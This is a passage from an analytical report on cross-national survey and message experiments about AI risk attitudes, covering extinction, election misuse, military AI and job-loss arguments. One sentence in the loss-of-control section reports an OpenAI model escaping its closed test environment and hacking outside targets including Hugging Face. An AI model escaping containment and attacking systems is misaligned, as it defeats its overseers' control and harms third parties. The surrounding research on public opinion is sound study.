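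Jungherr and colleagues tested invariance for six questions about military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention. They fitted a statistical model to the answers and checked how much worse it fitted when they forced its values to be the same in every country. The usual limit is a fall of 0.010 in a fit index whose maximum is 1. Forcing b to be equal lowered the index by 0.002, but forcing a to be equal too lowered it by another 0.015. The combined scale is therefore safe for studying which attitudes go with support for military AI, but not for ranking the nine countries by their average support. When they treated lethal and non-lethal uses separately, the fall was 0.009, just within the limit.

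This check needs several questions about the same attitude, and many message experiments have only one. Battiston and colleagues asked people a yes-or-no question about whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI. If "intervene" suggests regulation in one language and subsidies in another, the answers would not reveal it. Other robustness checks are no substitute. *Conditional Values* (2026), an analysis of attitudes to AI in 24 national samples, found nearly identical results when it kept only the survey items with enough answers in every country, but it still warns that such checks "do not establish language invariance".

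### Who is on the panel

Survey companies recruit differently in each country, so two national samples can differ in ways the two populations don't. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), a survey about ethical principles for AI, the average respondent was 42.0 years old in the United States, 33.8 in Germany and 32.5 in China. Under-35s made up 30% of the American sample and 61% of the German one. If a message added 10 points among under-35s and 4 points among everyone else in both countries, it would appear to add 5.8 points in the United States and 7.7 in Germany with these samples, even though Americans and Germans of the same age reacted identically.

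Researchers can correct for this by giving each age group the same weight in both countries. They can do so only for characteristics they recorded, and some have no common measure. In the job-loss experiment, 24% of Germans had a vocational qualification as their highest, a category that contains no Americans.

People who don't answer cause a similar problem. In the survey by Jungherr and colleagues, which covered only internet users, 28.5% of French respondents said they could not assess the military uses of AI, compared with 6.6% in China. Jungherr and colleagues think these people have not yet formed strong views. An experiment that dropped them would leave out more than a quarter of the French sample, quite possibly the people who are easiest to persuade.

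## Loss-of-control and extinction arguments in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands

Few researchers have tested loss-of-control arguments outside the United States. The largest project to do so was Hoes and Gilardi's distraction experiments, and only 14% of the 10,800 participants were British.

### Three experiments with news headlines

Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and their opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone or political slant. Each participant in a treatment group read five of these texts, all on the same theme: existential risks, immediate risks or benefits. The control group read none.

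All participants came from Prolific, an online survey panel, and nobody could take part twice. The samples were balanced for gender and ideology. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

In Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi asked people to rate "how likely you think it is AI will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, which they call AI's capability. They then realised that this question might mix up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In Study 3 they asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

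The table shows how reading the extinction headlines changed people's ratings.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | 1 (US) | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 (US) | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 (US) | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 1 (US) | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 (US) | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
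| | 3 (US) | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 (US and UK) | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 (US) | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 (US and UK) | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 (US) | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A p-value is the probability of getting an effect at least this far from zero if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, so at the usual 5% threshold they could expect three or four significant results by chance alone. The adjusted p-values correct for the number of hypotheses tested.

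The headlines made Americans think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. The effect was 0.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, or 7% of the scale's length, which is modest, but the treatment was only five headlines. The result also depends on the scale. On the ten-point scale in Study 3, the effect was about 3% of the scale's length and was not statistically significant after the correction.

If extinction headlines distracted people, the effects on perceived immediate risks should be negative. Six of the seven effects are positive, although only one of those six is significant after adjustment. Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of distraction. Their experiments cover only what individuals think. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, points out that extinction talk could still affect which problems institutions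 fund and regulate.

Participants in Study 3 thought existential harms less likely than immediate ones, even after reading about extinction. The University of Zurich therefore stressed in a press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that people worry much more about present risks. Yet participants rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally. Either many of them did not take the catastrophe literally, or a ten-point scale is too narrow to show how much worse human extinction would be than a biased algorithm.

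### What the experiments can show about Britain

Both significant effects on belief in existential risk come from Americans, because Hoes and Gilardi did not use the capability question in Study 2, the only study that included Britons. Their article gives only combined results for the two countries in that study. An average effect of +0.36 could mean +0.36 in each country, or +0.72 among Americans and no effect among Britons. Other researchers could check this using the public data and code.

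A separate estimate would probably not settle the matter, though. The effect of +0.36 had an unadjusted p-value of 0.03, which implies a standard error of about 0.17. Each country supplied half of the sample, so the standard error of the difference between them is about twice that, or 0.33. The true gap would have to be about 0.9 points (2.8 × 0.33), two and a half times the effect itself, for an 80% chance of detecting it.

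The only sign that extinction headlines distract people from immediate harms also comes from the mixed British and American sample. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, which just misses statistical significance (adjusted p = 0.051). Hoes and Gilardi did not find this effect again in Study 3, but all the participants in that study were American. If the Americans in Study 2 reacted like those in Study 3 (+0.11), the Britons must have averaged about −0.95 for the combined effect to be −0.42. That would be more than twice as large as any effect in the table, so I think chance is the better explanation. Still, the American replication can't rule out that extinction headlines distract Britons.

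### The American-Dutch study

Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to educate the public about threats to humanity's survival, ran an earlier and much rougher test on Americans and Dutch people. *Paper summary* (Otto, 2023) describes ten surveys of 50 Prolific users each. Participants ranked the events they thought could cause human extinction within a century and estimated the probability that AI would do so. They then read an article or watched a video about the danger from AI and answered the same questions again.

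The average estimated probability rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. On average, 40% of people moved AI up their list or added it, with a range of 26% to 64% depending on the article or video. Videos raised estimates by 4.8 points more than articles did, and women's estimates rose by 4.3 points more than men's.

Georgiadis used no control group, and people who answer a question, watch an alarming video and then answer the question again can guess which answer the researcher hopes for. The ranking measure also counted a fall in AI's position as no effect. If 20% of people moved AI up and another 20% moved it down at random, Georgiadis would have counted 20% as more aware. The average probability is more reliable here because falls cancel out rises.

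With 50 people per survey, a result of 40% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so many of the differences between the media items may be noise, though the item that reached 64% probably was better than average. Georgiadis didn't measure how long the effect lasted. A commenter on the post warned that Prolific users are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

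Georgiadis examined country of residence, but Otto's summary gives results by gender and education, not separately for Americans and Dutch people. The study is useful early evidence that people revise their estimates straight after seeing such material, but the combined average of 20.3% does not show whether the Dutch revised theirs as much as Americans did.

### American opinion since those experiments

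The Observatory has continued to ask Americans to name three possible causes of human extinction, in a question that doesn't mention AI. *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share who named AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the latest survey, in 2026. *Polls and surveys*, a list kept by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, gives 19% for both Britain and the Netherlands, compared with 15% for the United States. If each sample had about 300 people, as the American ones did, chance could easily produce that four-point gap.

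These are measures of baseline awareness, but they affect how much a campaigner today can learn from the 2024 experiments, because more Americans now know the argument before anyone tests it on them. Concern has also risen among liberals but not conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% now. If Hoes and Gilardi repeated the experiments with ideologically balanced American samples, the liberals would therefore start out more concerned than the conservatives, and an average effect might hide a growing political split.

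Campaigners can also cite a real incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed test environment and hacked outside targets, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to messages about AI risk. The most successful narrative began with present problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, moved on to the OpenAI incident, and ended with future catastrophe. It worked with both sexes and both ideologies. There was no control group, so it's impossible to say whether the part about catastrophe added anything to the earlier parts.

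### A British trial that measured action

Social Change Lab ran a preregistered randomised trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a tech founder who wants safety campaigners to change their message, participants read about different harms from AI and the Lab then measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, job loss scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

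The index is presumably relative, since the top topic scored exactly 100. If so, extinction's score of 14 means that it moved people much less than the other topics did. It does not mean that 14% of readers acted or that the message failed completely. The British result matches the American MaxDiff test by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which existential risk also came last, although that test did not measure willingness to act.

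This is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's results, because a message can make readers more convinced that AI might kill everyone without making them more inclined to sign a petition about it. Campaigners could therefore disagree about whether the same message works, depending on whether they want to change beliefs or collect signatures.

According to the forum post, real protests show the same pattern. About 300 people came to PauseAI's biggest protest, in London in February 2026, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures. This comparison is weak because signing a petition takes much less effort than marching, and the two groups lived in different countries. Another case in the post fits its thesis poorly. The campaign group ControlAI used the extinction argument to win public backing from more than a hundred British parliamentarians.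 The argument may work better on people with the power to pass laws.

### Beyond the three countries

No published experiment seems to have tested an extinction message on the public in Germany, France or Japan. The closest evidence comes from *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), a survey funded by the German Research Foundation. In it, 1,100 members of the public and 119 AI experts rated how likely AI was to destroy humanity within ten years. The public's average rating was −19.8% and the experts' was −76.0%, where negative numbers mean unlikely, so the experts dismissed the possibility much more strongly. The survey measured existing views and did not test whether a message would change them.

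A Chinese experiment comes closer to testing persuasion. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes data from 635 adults in April 2026. The texts about AI risk varied in whether the risk was visible and in who was speaking: an AI, scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media or popular science commentators. Zhang measured how credible people found the information and how much they feared and trusted AI. With about 106 people per source, the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large differences between two sources, of around 0.4 standard deviations. It also concerned AI risk in general rather than extinction.

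### Should a threat to everyone persuade everyone?

There is a simple reason to expect extinction messages to travel well. A warning about jobs depends on the local labour market, and a warning about foreign technology depends on who owns it, but nobody is exempt from extinction. As an argument, this has three premises:

1. Extinction would kill people in every country.
2. People respond to a warning according to how much the danger threatens them.
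3. People in different countries who read the same warning come to believe it to the same degree.

If all three are true, an extinction message should have about the same effect everywhere.

The first premise is true by definition, but it doesn't cover every loss-of-control message. An AI that escaped and damaged power grids or banks might hurt some countries far more than others.

The second premise fits badly with the British trial, where the harm with the most victims moved people least. Extinction threatens no group in particular, whereas a data centre affects the people who live near it, and even a message about fully autonomous weapons gives people an army to blame. Audiences within one country can also disagree widely about extinction, although they all face the same danger. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares how many people in different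 groups of Americans agree with a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024, as did 70% of voters in a 2023 poll. Among 89 people who came to a Harvard event on the subject, 93% agreed beforehand and 96% afterwards.

The country matters most for the third premise. Readers can't check whether AI might escape human control, so they must rely on whoever tells them. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, which summarises an Oxford master's dissertation based on 1,200 Americans, identifies fear and the credibility of the message as the main factors in raising people's sense of risk. A message can lose credibility when it is translated for another country. For example, a headline in the style of the *New York Times* may sound authoritative in Boston but merely foreign in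 Rotterdam.

A country's own experts may not want to make these arguments either. AlgorithmWatch, an organisation based in Berlin, writes in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that it takes long-term risks seriously, but it objects to the outsized attention superintelligence receives and concentrates on present and near-future problems. A German who trusts AlgorithmWatch would hear a different emphasis from a Briton who trusts ControlAI.

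Someone who believes the warning may still see no use in a national law. The Oxford dissertation found that support for regulation seemed to depend even more on conveying that the regulation would work than on fear. The United States Congress can pass laws that bind OpenAI at home. The Dutch parliament can restrict what companies sell in the Netherlands, but that wouldn't protect the Dutch from a system that escaped in California. A Dutch government can do more about job loss, because it can tax companies or retrain workers within its own borders.

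Britain is somewhere in between. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports that 74% of Britons in a poll with YouGov favoured making the national AI safety institute a regulator. For a country without leading AI companies, an international treaty is a more obvious remedy than a national regulator. PauseAI lists a British poll in which over 60% backed a global treaty banning superintelligence, and an American one in which 49% supported a treaty against smarter-than-human AI and 20% opposed it. Because the questions differed, these figures don't show that Britons support a treaty more than Americans do.

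The objection about remedies concerns people's support for laws, not their belief in the danger. Dutch readers could raise their estimate of the extinction risk as much as Americans do and still change their support for a national law less. Researchers could test this by giving people in each country the same warning, then randomly assigning them to read about a national law, a treaty or no remedy. They could also vary the messenger, as Zhang did, and ask Lundgren and Tallberg's question about whether people's own country should work with others on global problems even if it loses some sovereignty. If the objection is right, adding a treaty to the warning should help most among people who say yes.

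## Misuse arguments about elections, deception and weapons

Readers in different countries have different people in mind when they consider who might misuse AI, whereas the culprit in a loss-of-control argument can be the same everywhere because it is a machine.

### Four possible culprits

A message about misuse can accuse domestic politicians, criminals, foreign states or the country's own military. Each accusation suggests a different remedy.

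| Culprit | Sample message | Obvious remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic politicians | *Candidates are using AI to fake videos of their opponents.* | Election rules |
| Criminals | *Fraudsters are using AI to write emails that seem to come from your bank.* | Policing, duties for banks and AI companies |
| Foreign states | *A hostile government is flooding our networks with AI-made lies.* | Sanctions, or better AI at home |
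| The country's own military | *Our army is buying weapons that choose whom to kill.* | A law or treaty requiring human control |

Many messages leave out the culprit, so readers supply one from the politics they know. On reading *Fake videos could decide the next election*, an American Democrat may think of Republicans, and a Taiwanese reader may think of China. Similarly, *Machines will soon kill without asking anyone* may make a Finn picture Russian machines and an American picture American ones.

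The available experiments are mostly about politicians. They say little about criminals or, apart from the American MaxDiff test, about weapons of mass destruction.

### Faked campaign videos in the United States

*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2026) reports three preregistered studies from 2024 with more than 7,600 Americans. The first was a survey in which 1,199 people each rated some of 15 ways campaigns use AI. Between 69% and 76% were worried about each of the five deceptive uses, such as faked videos of an opponent, compared with 50% for campaigns using AI to allocate their resources.

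The second study was a message experiment with 1,985 people. The messages appear in full in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), an earlier version of the article. According to the message about deception, candidates "from all parties" make videos in which an opponent appears to say or do something scandalous. The message is fairly mild, and even mentions that such videos sometimes reach people parties find hard to engage.

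All participants were then asked whether the development, training and use of powerful AI "should be stopped immediately and forbidden for the time being". In the control group 29% said yes, compared with 38% of those who had read about deception. This effect of 9 percentage points has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. The group that read about deception also showed more support for strict oversight of AI in elections and for putting safety before innovation.

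Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke suggest that fake campaign videos can increase support for a halt on all powerful AI because people treat a prominent case as an example of what the whole technology is like. Campaigners often call for a halt when they warn about extinction, but this result suggests that misuse arguments can build support for one too.

Two other groups read about ordinary uses of AI, such as drafting emails or tailoring messages to voters. On a scale from 1 to 7, they were about 0.6 points less worried than the control group, while readers of the deception text were about 0.7 points more worried. The control group had apparently been imagining more worrying uses. News coverage may be one reason, since 64% of 3,333 articles about AI in American elections dealt with deception and only 9% with the ordinary uses. Reading about ordinary uses did not reduce support for a ban, though.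 Across all four groups, 32.5% supported one, which implies 31–32% among people who had read about ordinary uses.

In the third study, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke recruited about 1,500 each of Democrats, Republicans and Independents. Some read that Democratic candidates were faking videos, some read that Republican candidates were doing so, and the rest read nothing. Neither accusation made the accused party less popular, even among its opponents, and equivalence tests ruled out any substantial change.

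Democrats became more supportive of a ban whichever party the text accused. In the control group, 28% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans supported it. If the three groups within each sample were equally large, the published averages imply that about 38% of Democrats and 42% of Republicans who read the message supported a ban, increases of about 10 and 2.5 points. The difference between these increases, about 7 points, has a standard error of 3.7 and is just short of statistical significance, so it isn't safe to conclude that the argument works only on Democrats. But a campaigner who targeted Republicans because more of them already supported a ban would have chosen the wrong audience.

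### Rival parties and foreign interference

The same three researchers also surveyed 1,199 Americans in April 2024 and 1,200 Taiwanese in late January 2024, two weeks after Taiwan's presidential election, for *Explaining public preferences for regulating Artificial Intelligence in election campaigns* (Rauchfleisch, Jungherr and Wuttke, 2025). The surveys did not include a persuasive message, so the results are correlations.

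Perceived AI risk averaged 5.17 out of 7 in both the United States and Taiwan, but support for regulating AI in election campaigns was higher in the United States (5.09) than in Taiwan (4.60). Translation could account for the difference.

| What went with support for regulation | United States | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| One point more perceived AI risk | +0.34 | +0.50 |
| One point more perceived AI benefit | −0.12 | +0.12 |
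| Identifying with a party, compared with non-partisans | Democrats +0.43, Republicans +0.26 | Pan-Green +0.25, Pan-Blue +0.16 (not significant), Taiwan People's Party −0.05 (not significant) |

In both the United States and Taiwan, people who saw more risk in AI wanted more regulation. Americans who expected AI to do a lot of good tended to want fewer rules for campaigns, while Taiwanese people who expected the same tended to want more.

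Rauchfleisch and colleagues also asked respondents how strongly campaigns influence them personally and voters in general. In the United States, support for regulation was highest among people who thought campaigns swayed others but not themselves. In Taiwan, it was highest among those who thought campaigns swayed everyone, including themselves.

This could be because Americans and Taiwanese worried about different culprits. American debate concentrated on misuse by domestic partisans, and earlier research found that Americans usually blame the other side for disinformation, so supporters of both parties could want rules to restrain their opponents. In Taiwan, the main fear was disinformation from China, which threatens everybody. The Pan-Green camp, led by the governing Democratic Progressive Party, saw itself as the main target, and its supporters favoured regulation more than non-partisans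 did. The presidential candidate of the Taiwan People's Party, by contrast, had released an AI model of his own voice and encouraged supporters to make things with it.

This explanation fits the numbers, but the surveys had no question about whom people blamed. A researcher could test it by naming a culprit in the American deception text for a randomly chosen group of readers. If the explanation is right, naming China should have little effect in Taiwan, where readers already assume China is responsible, and a larger effect in the United States.

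The results of the American experiments may not hold in other countries for other reasons too. Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke expect that deception might cause less of a backlash in Asian democracies with more permissive campaigns. They also expect that Europeans might object more strongly to AI in voter outreach, because targeting people by their behaviour is more controversial in Europe. Taiwan's lower support for regulation can't confirm the first prediction, because it reflects baseline opinion rather than a reaction to a message.

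### Campaign chatbots in the United States and Britain

A later experiment partly tests the prediction about Europe. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 1,800 people each in Britain and the United States in February and March 2026. Participants named a political issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign on the other side that wanted to contact people. The contact would come from either a human or an AI chatbot and would aim either to inform or to persuade.

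The table shows the effects on seven-point scales. An asterisk marks results that are not statistically significant.

| Judgement of the outreach | AI instead of a human: US | AI instead of a human: UK | Persuading instead of informing: US | Persuading instead of informing: UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | −0.58 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.57 |
| Has a positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 | −0.30 | −0.31 |
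| Threatens my freedom | +0.19 | +0.27 | +0.87 | +0.79 |
| Makes me avoid campaigns | +0.38 | +0.50 | +0.42 | +0.56 |
| Makes me think worse of the organisation | +0.55 | +0.48 | +0.38 | +0.40 |
| Willing to take part | +0.02* | −0.03* | −0.18* | −0.23 |

The effects of using AI have the same sign in both countries on all five significant rows. For acceptability, they are also close in size. The gap between −0.58 and −0.55 has a standard error of about 0.09, so its 90% confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.12. The two effects are therefore equivalent if gaps of less than 0.2 points are too small to matter. The British results don't support the prediction that Europeans would object more strongly, but the experiment was about chatbots rather than targeting, and Germans may feel differently.

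Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expected a chatbot that tries to persuade to cause more offence than the sum of two separate effects, that of using a chatbot and that of trying to persuade. They found no such extra effect. In Britain, the combination was somewhat less damaging than the sum of the two effects on four outcomes. No such interaction was significant in the United States. These results don't establish a difference between the countries. On positive impact, for example, the interaction was 0.39 in Britain and 0.08 in the United States, a gap of 0.31 with a standard error of about 0.20.

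The organisations that used chatbots lost goodwill in this experiment, whereas American parties accused of faking videos did not. This may be because the campaign was unnamed, so participants had no existing loyalty to it or dislike of it.

People who already saw AI as risky also reacted more strongly to the chatbot. Each extra point of perceived risk increased the effect of AI on avoiding campaigns by 0.20 in both countries. The pattern was the reverse in the American figures on a ban, where the party with less initial support seems to have moved more.

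Warnings about AI in elections might also weaken trust in the elections themselves. Sanhueza, in *AI, Misinformation, and Electoral Integrity*, describes a vignette experiment on this question in Australia and Canada. Respondents read texts about AI threats to elections, which varied at random in how different actors acknowledged the danger. Sanhueza then measured trust in electoral outcomes and support for democracy. Voting is compulsory in Australia and voluntary in Canada, and the two countries also run elections differently. The abstract gives no results. In the American experiment, reading about faked videos had no significant effect on whether people thought elections were fair.

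### Military AI in nine countries

Weapons are the clearest case in which the people accused of misusing AI may be on one's own side. In the nine-country survey that began in late January 2026, Jungherr and colleagues asked people to rate how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The table shows the average ratings for two of these uses, analysing satellite images and a defence system that destroys enemy units "without human intervention", as well as how much risk people saw in AI generally.

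| Country | Analysing satellite images | Destroying enemy units without human intervention | Perceived AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 5.08 | 3.89 | 5.39 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.15 | 4.91 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.22 | 5.07 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.31 | 5.30 |
| France | 5.39 | 4.42 | 5.43 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 4.65 | 4.99 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 4.87 | 5.28 |
| China | 5.50 | 4.98 | 4.56 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.06 | 5.12 |

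The fully autonomous system was the least accepted of the six uses in every country, but its average rating was below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain. This is surprising because people in all nine countries also agreed, on average, that machines should never decide over life and death without human control. In Taiwan, agreement with that statement averaged 5.71, while acceptance of the autonomous system averaged 5.06. The wording may explain some of this, since the statement is about "machines" in general and the question describes a *defence* system that attacks an *enemy*. A message that accuses the country's own army of building killer robots might meet more resistance than agreement with the general principle suggests.

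### When fear of AI does not mean restraint

Campaigners often assume that making people more afraid of AI will make them want more restraint. The American deception experiment supports this, because the same text raised both worry and support for a ban. The surveys in the United States and Taiwan also support it, because people who saw more risk wanted more regulation of campaigns.

In the nine-country survey, people who perceived more risk from AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what Jungherr and colleagues had predicted in their preregistration. Each extra point of perceived risk was associated with an average of 0.10 points more support across the six military uses, after adjusting for other attitudes and differences between countries. For the fully autonomous lethal system, the figure was 0.15. Perceived benefit had a much stronger association with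 support, at 0.45 points for each extra point.

Within countries, people who were more fearful of AI were, if anything, more supportive of military AI. The averages for China and Britain suggest the opposite relationship. Chinese respondents saw the least risk in AI and were the most supportive of military AI, while Britons saw nearly the most risk and were the least supportive.

One possible reason is that people who think AI is dangerous also think their country must not leave it to its enemies. The evidence for this arms-race explanation is patchy. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who distrusted Russia more were slightly more supportive of military AI, but distrust of China had no clear association with support in any of the nine countries, even Taiwan. Another possibility is that people who follow AI closely see it as powerful, and so expect both more danger and more military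 value from it.

A more mundane explanation is that some people choose high numbers on every question. That would create a positive correlation between perceived risk and support for military AI even if the two were unrelated. But it should also have produced a positive correlation between support for the autonomous system and moral opposition to such weapons, and that correlation was negative.

The survey was correlational, so it can't show what would happen if a message made people more afraid. It also measured fear of AI in general rather than of AI weapons. But it does show that people who already see AI as dangerous don't necessarily support restraint.

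Support for a restriction probably also depends on whom it binds. Election rules bind all parties, but a country that gives up AI weapons on its own restrains only its own army. A person could consistently fear AI, support a treaty against autonomous weapons and still want their army to have them until other countries sign. The survey measured which uses people considered appropriate, not whether they wanted a treaty.

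An experiment in Finland could distinguish between these possibilities. Some participants would read that Russia is building autonomous weapons, others would read that the Finnish army is, and a control group would read nothing. Everyone would then answer questions about Finnish military AI and about a treaty. Both messages might raise fear equally, but if the arms-race explanation is right, the one about Russia would raise support for Finnish military AI.

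## Job-loss arguments in the United States, Germany, Italy and beyond

Job loss is the easiest of the four arguments to compare across countries, because Battiston and colleagues tested the same three texts on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They ran the study between 10 October and 4 November 2024, just before the American presidential election.

### Three speeches about automation

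Each text was a short speech by an invented politician. In the pessimistic speech, the job-loss message from the earlier calculations, jobs disappear, pay and working conditions get worse, "tech tycoons" collect the benefits, and the politician promises to protect workers. In the optimistic speech, productivity rises, new jobs appear, and the politician promises to promote automation and AI. In the balanced speech, the politician calls the future uncertain and promises both to promote the technology and to protect workers. About 2,700 people read each speech, and a control group of 3,304 read none.

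Every speech combined a forecast with a promise, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Someone who asked for intervention after the pessimistic speech may have feared for jobs or may just have liked the promise. Readers also had to answer questions about the speech correctly before continuing, which makes this a stronger treatment than a leaflet that most people skim.

| Effect in percentage points | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
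|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene on automation and AI | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Gives job losses as an argument | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign a petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | +0.8 (not significant) |

The pessimistic speech raised demand for intervention even though 66% of the control group already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. The extra mentions of job losses came mostly from people who had been optimistic about the technology before they read the speech, which makes sense because the pessimists had less to learn from it.

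The speeches did not significantly change how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs. Readers of the pessimistic speech seem to have become more worried about other people's jobs, or about the economy, than about their own jobs.

Respondents could support as many of nine policies as they liked. All three speeches, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for redistribution, education and constraints on big technology companies. Since opposite arguments had the same effect, the arguments probably weren't the cause. Perhaps reading any speech on the subject made people choose more policies. A tax on robots was an exception, as readers of the pessimistic speech supported it significantly more than readers of the optimistic one. Support for innovation tax credits rose 3.3 points with the optimistic speech and 3.6 with the balanced one.

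### Wanting action without taking it

Battiston and colleagues also posted three petitions on Change.org, one matching each speech. About 43% of all participants said they would sign one, but only about 3% did. The survey company allowed the link to the petitions only at the end of the survey, which probably reduced the number of signatures. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one.

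Nobody can link these signatures to the speech each signer read, so the effects in the table concern only stated willingness to sign. The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, fits the optimistic and balanced speeches but not the pessimistic one, whose effect on willingness to sign has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2 to +3 points. Campaigners who use the job-loss argument therefore need not fear putting people off. The speech persuaded people that politicians should act, but it didn't make them noticeably more willing to act themselves.

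The persuasion also did not clearly last. When 2,991 of the participants answered again about two months later, the groups no longer differed detectably in their demand for intervention (p = 0.80). If the four groups shrank in proportion, a direct comparison between the pessimistic group and the control group would have had about an 80% chance of detecting the original 6.7-point effect, but could easily have missed one half that size. Between the two surveys, Donald Trump won the American election and the German government fell, which gave people other things to think about.

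### Results by country

An asterisk marks effects that are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Effect in percentage points | United States | Germany | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic speech on demand for intervention | +6.3 | +2.7* | +10.8 |
| Balanced speech on demand for intervention | +2.8* | +0.3* | +8.5 |
| Optimistic speech on demand for intervention | −5.7 | −2.4* | +0.4* |
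| Pessimistic speech on giving job losses as an argument | +11.5 | +7.0 | +17.3 |
| Pessimistic speech on willingness to sign | +2.4* | +1.2* | −0.7* |
| Balanced speech on willingness to sign | −5.1 | −2.2* | −3.0* |
| Optimistic speech on willingness to sign | −5.1 | −1.4* | −1.9* |

In every country, the pessimistic speech raised demand for intervention most, followed by the balanced speech and then the optimistic one. A German or Italian campaigner who chose the speech that worked best in the United States would therefore have chosen the most effective of the three for their own country.

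Battiston and colleagues report no significant differences by country in the size of the effects, although Italy and Germany differ by 8.1 points. The arguments that people wrote down show a similar gap. The pessimistic speech increased mentions of job losses by 10.3 points more in Italy than in Germany, with a standard error of about 3.0. Both results come from the same people, so the second only partly confirms the first.

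The drop in willingness to sign is statistically significant only in the United States, but it probably isn't unique to Americans. The optimistic speech's effects in the United States and Germany differ by 3.7 points, with a standard error of about 3.0, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Why parties leave the issue alone

Battiston and colleagues wanted to explain why politicians say so little about AI when so many voters want them to act. They searched party leaders' Facebook posts and the main parties' latest election programmes and found that automation and AI were minor topics in all three countries.

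Battiston and colleagues' explanation is that the issue doesn't divide voters in a way that parties can use. Populist parties look for topics on which voters take extreme positions, but the speeches mostly weakened people's prior beliefs. Among those willing to sign a petition, the optimistic and balanced speeches also shifted support towards the balanced petition. Mainstream parties usually offer redistribution or regulation, but voters who became more worried about jobs did not clearly become more supportive of either. It is also uncertain who will win and who will lose from AI, so no party knows which voters to appeal to. Battiston and colleagues add that in earlier research, promises to protect workers won less support when the threat was automation than when it was immigration or offshoring.

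This explanation fits the results for the pessimistic speech less well. To measure polarization, Battiston and colleagues multiplied the share of people on the optimistic side by the share on the pessimistic side, and then by four. The index is 1 if everybody takes a side and the sides are equal, and 0 if one side is empty. Compared with the control group, the balanced speech lowered the index by 0.095 and the optimistic speech lowered it by 0.037, while the pessimistic speech raised it by 0.013. A party that only warned about job losses would have gained support for intervention with no measurable loss of mobilization. But real parties have rivals who respond, so their voters hear both speeches.

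Other researchers expect AI to become more politically divisive, at least in North America. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about AI's effect on the economy. Many believed that it harms consumers and replaces workers' skills instead of complementing them. These people favoured policies that delay job losses over policies that help workers adapt, and the beliefs already followed party lines. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes the worry that politicians could easily exploit this division.

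The two studies can both be right. The index in the three-country experiment depends on which petitions people choose, not which parties they support, so a public with mostly moderate views can still split along party lines. The North American study shows where a politician might find an audience, but not how that audience would react.

### Telling people that their fears are exaggerated

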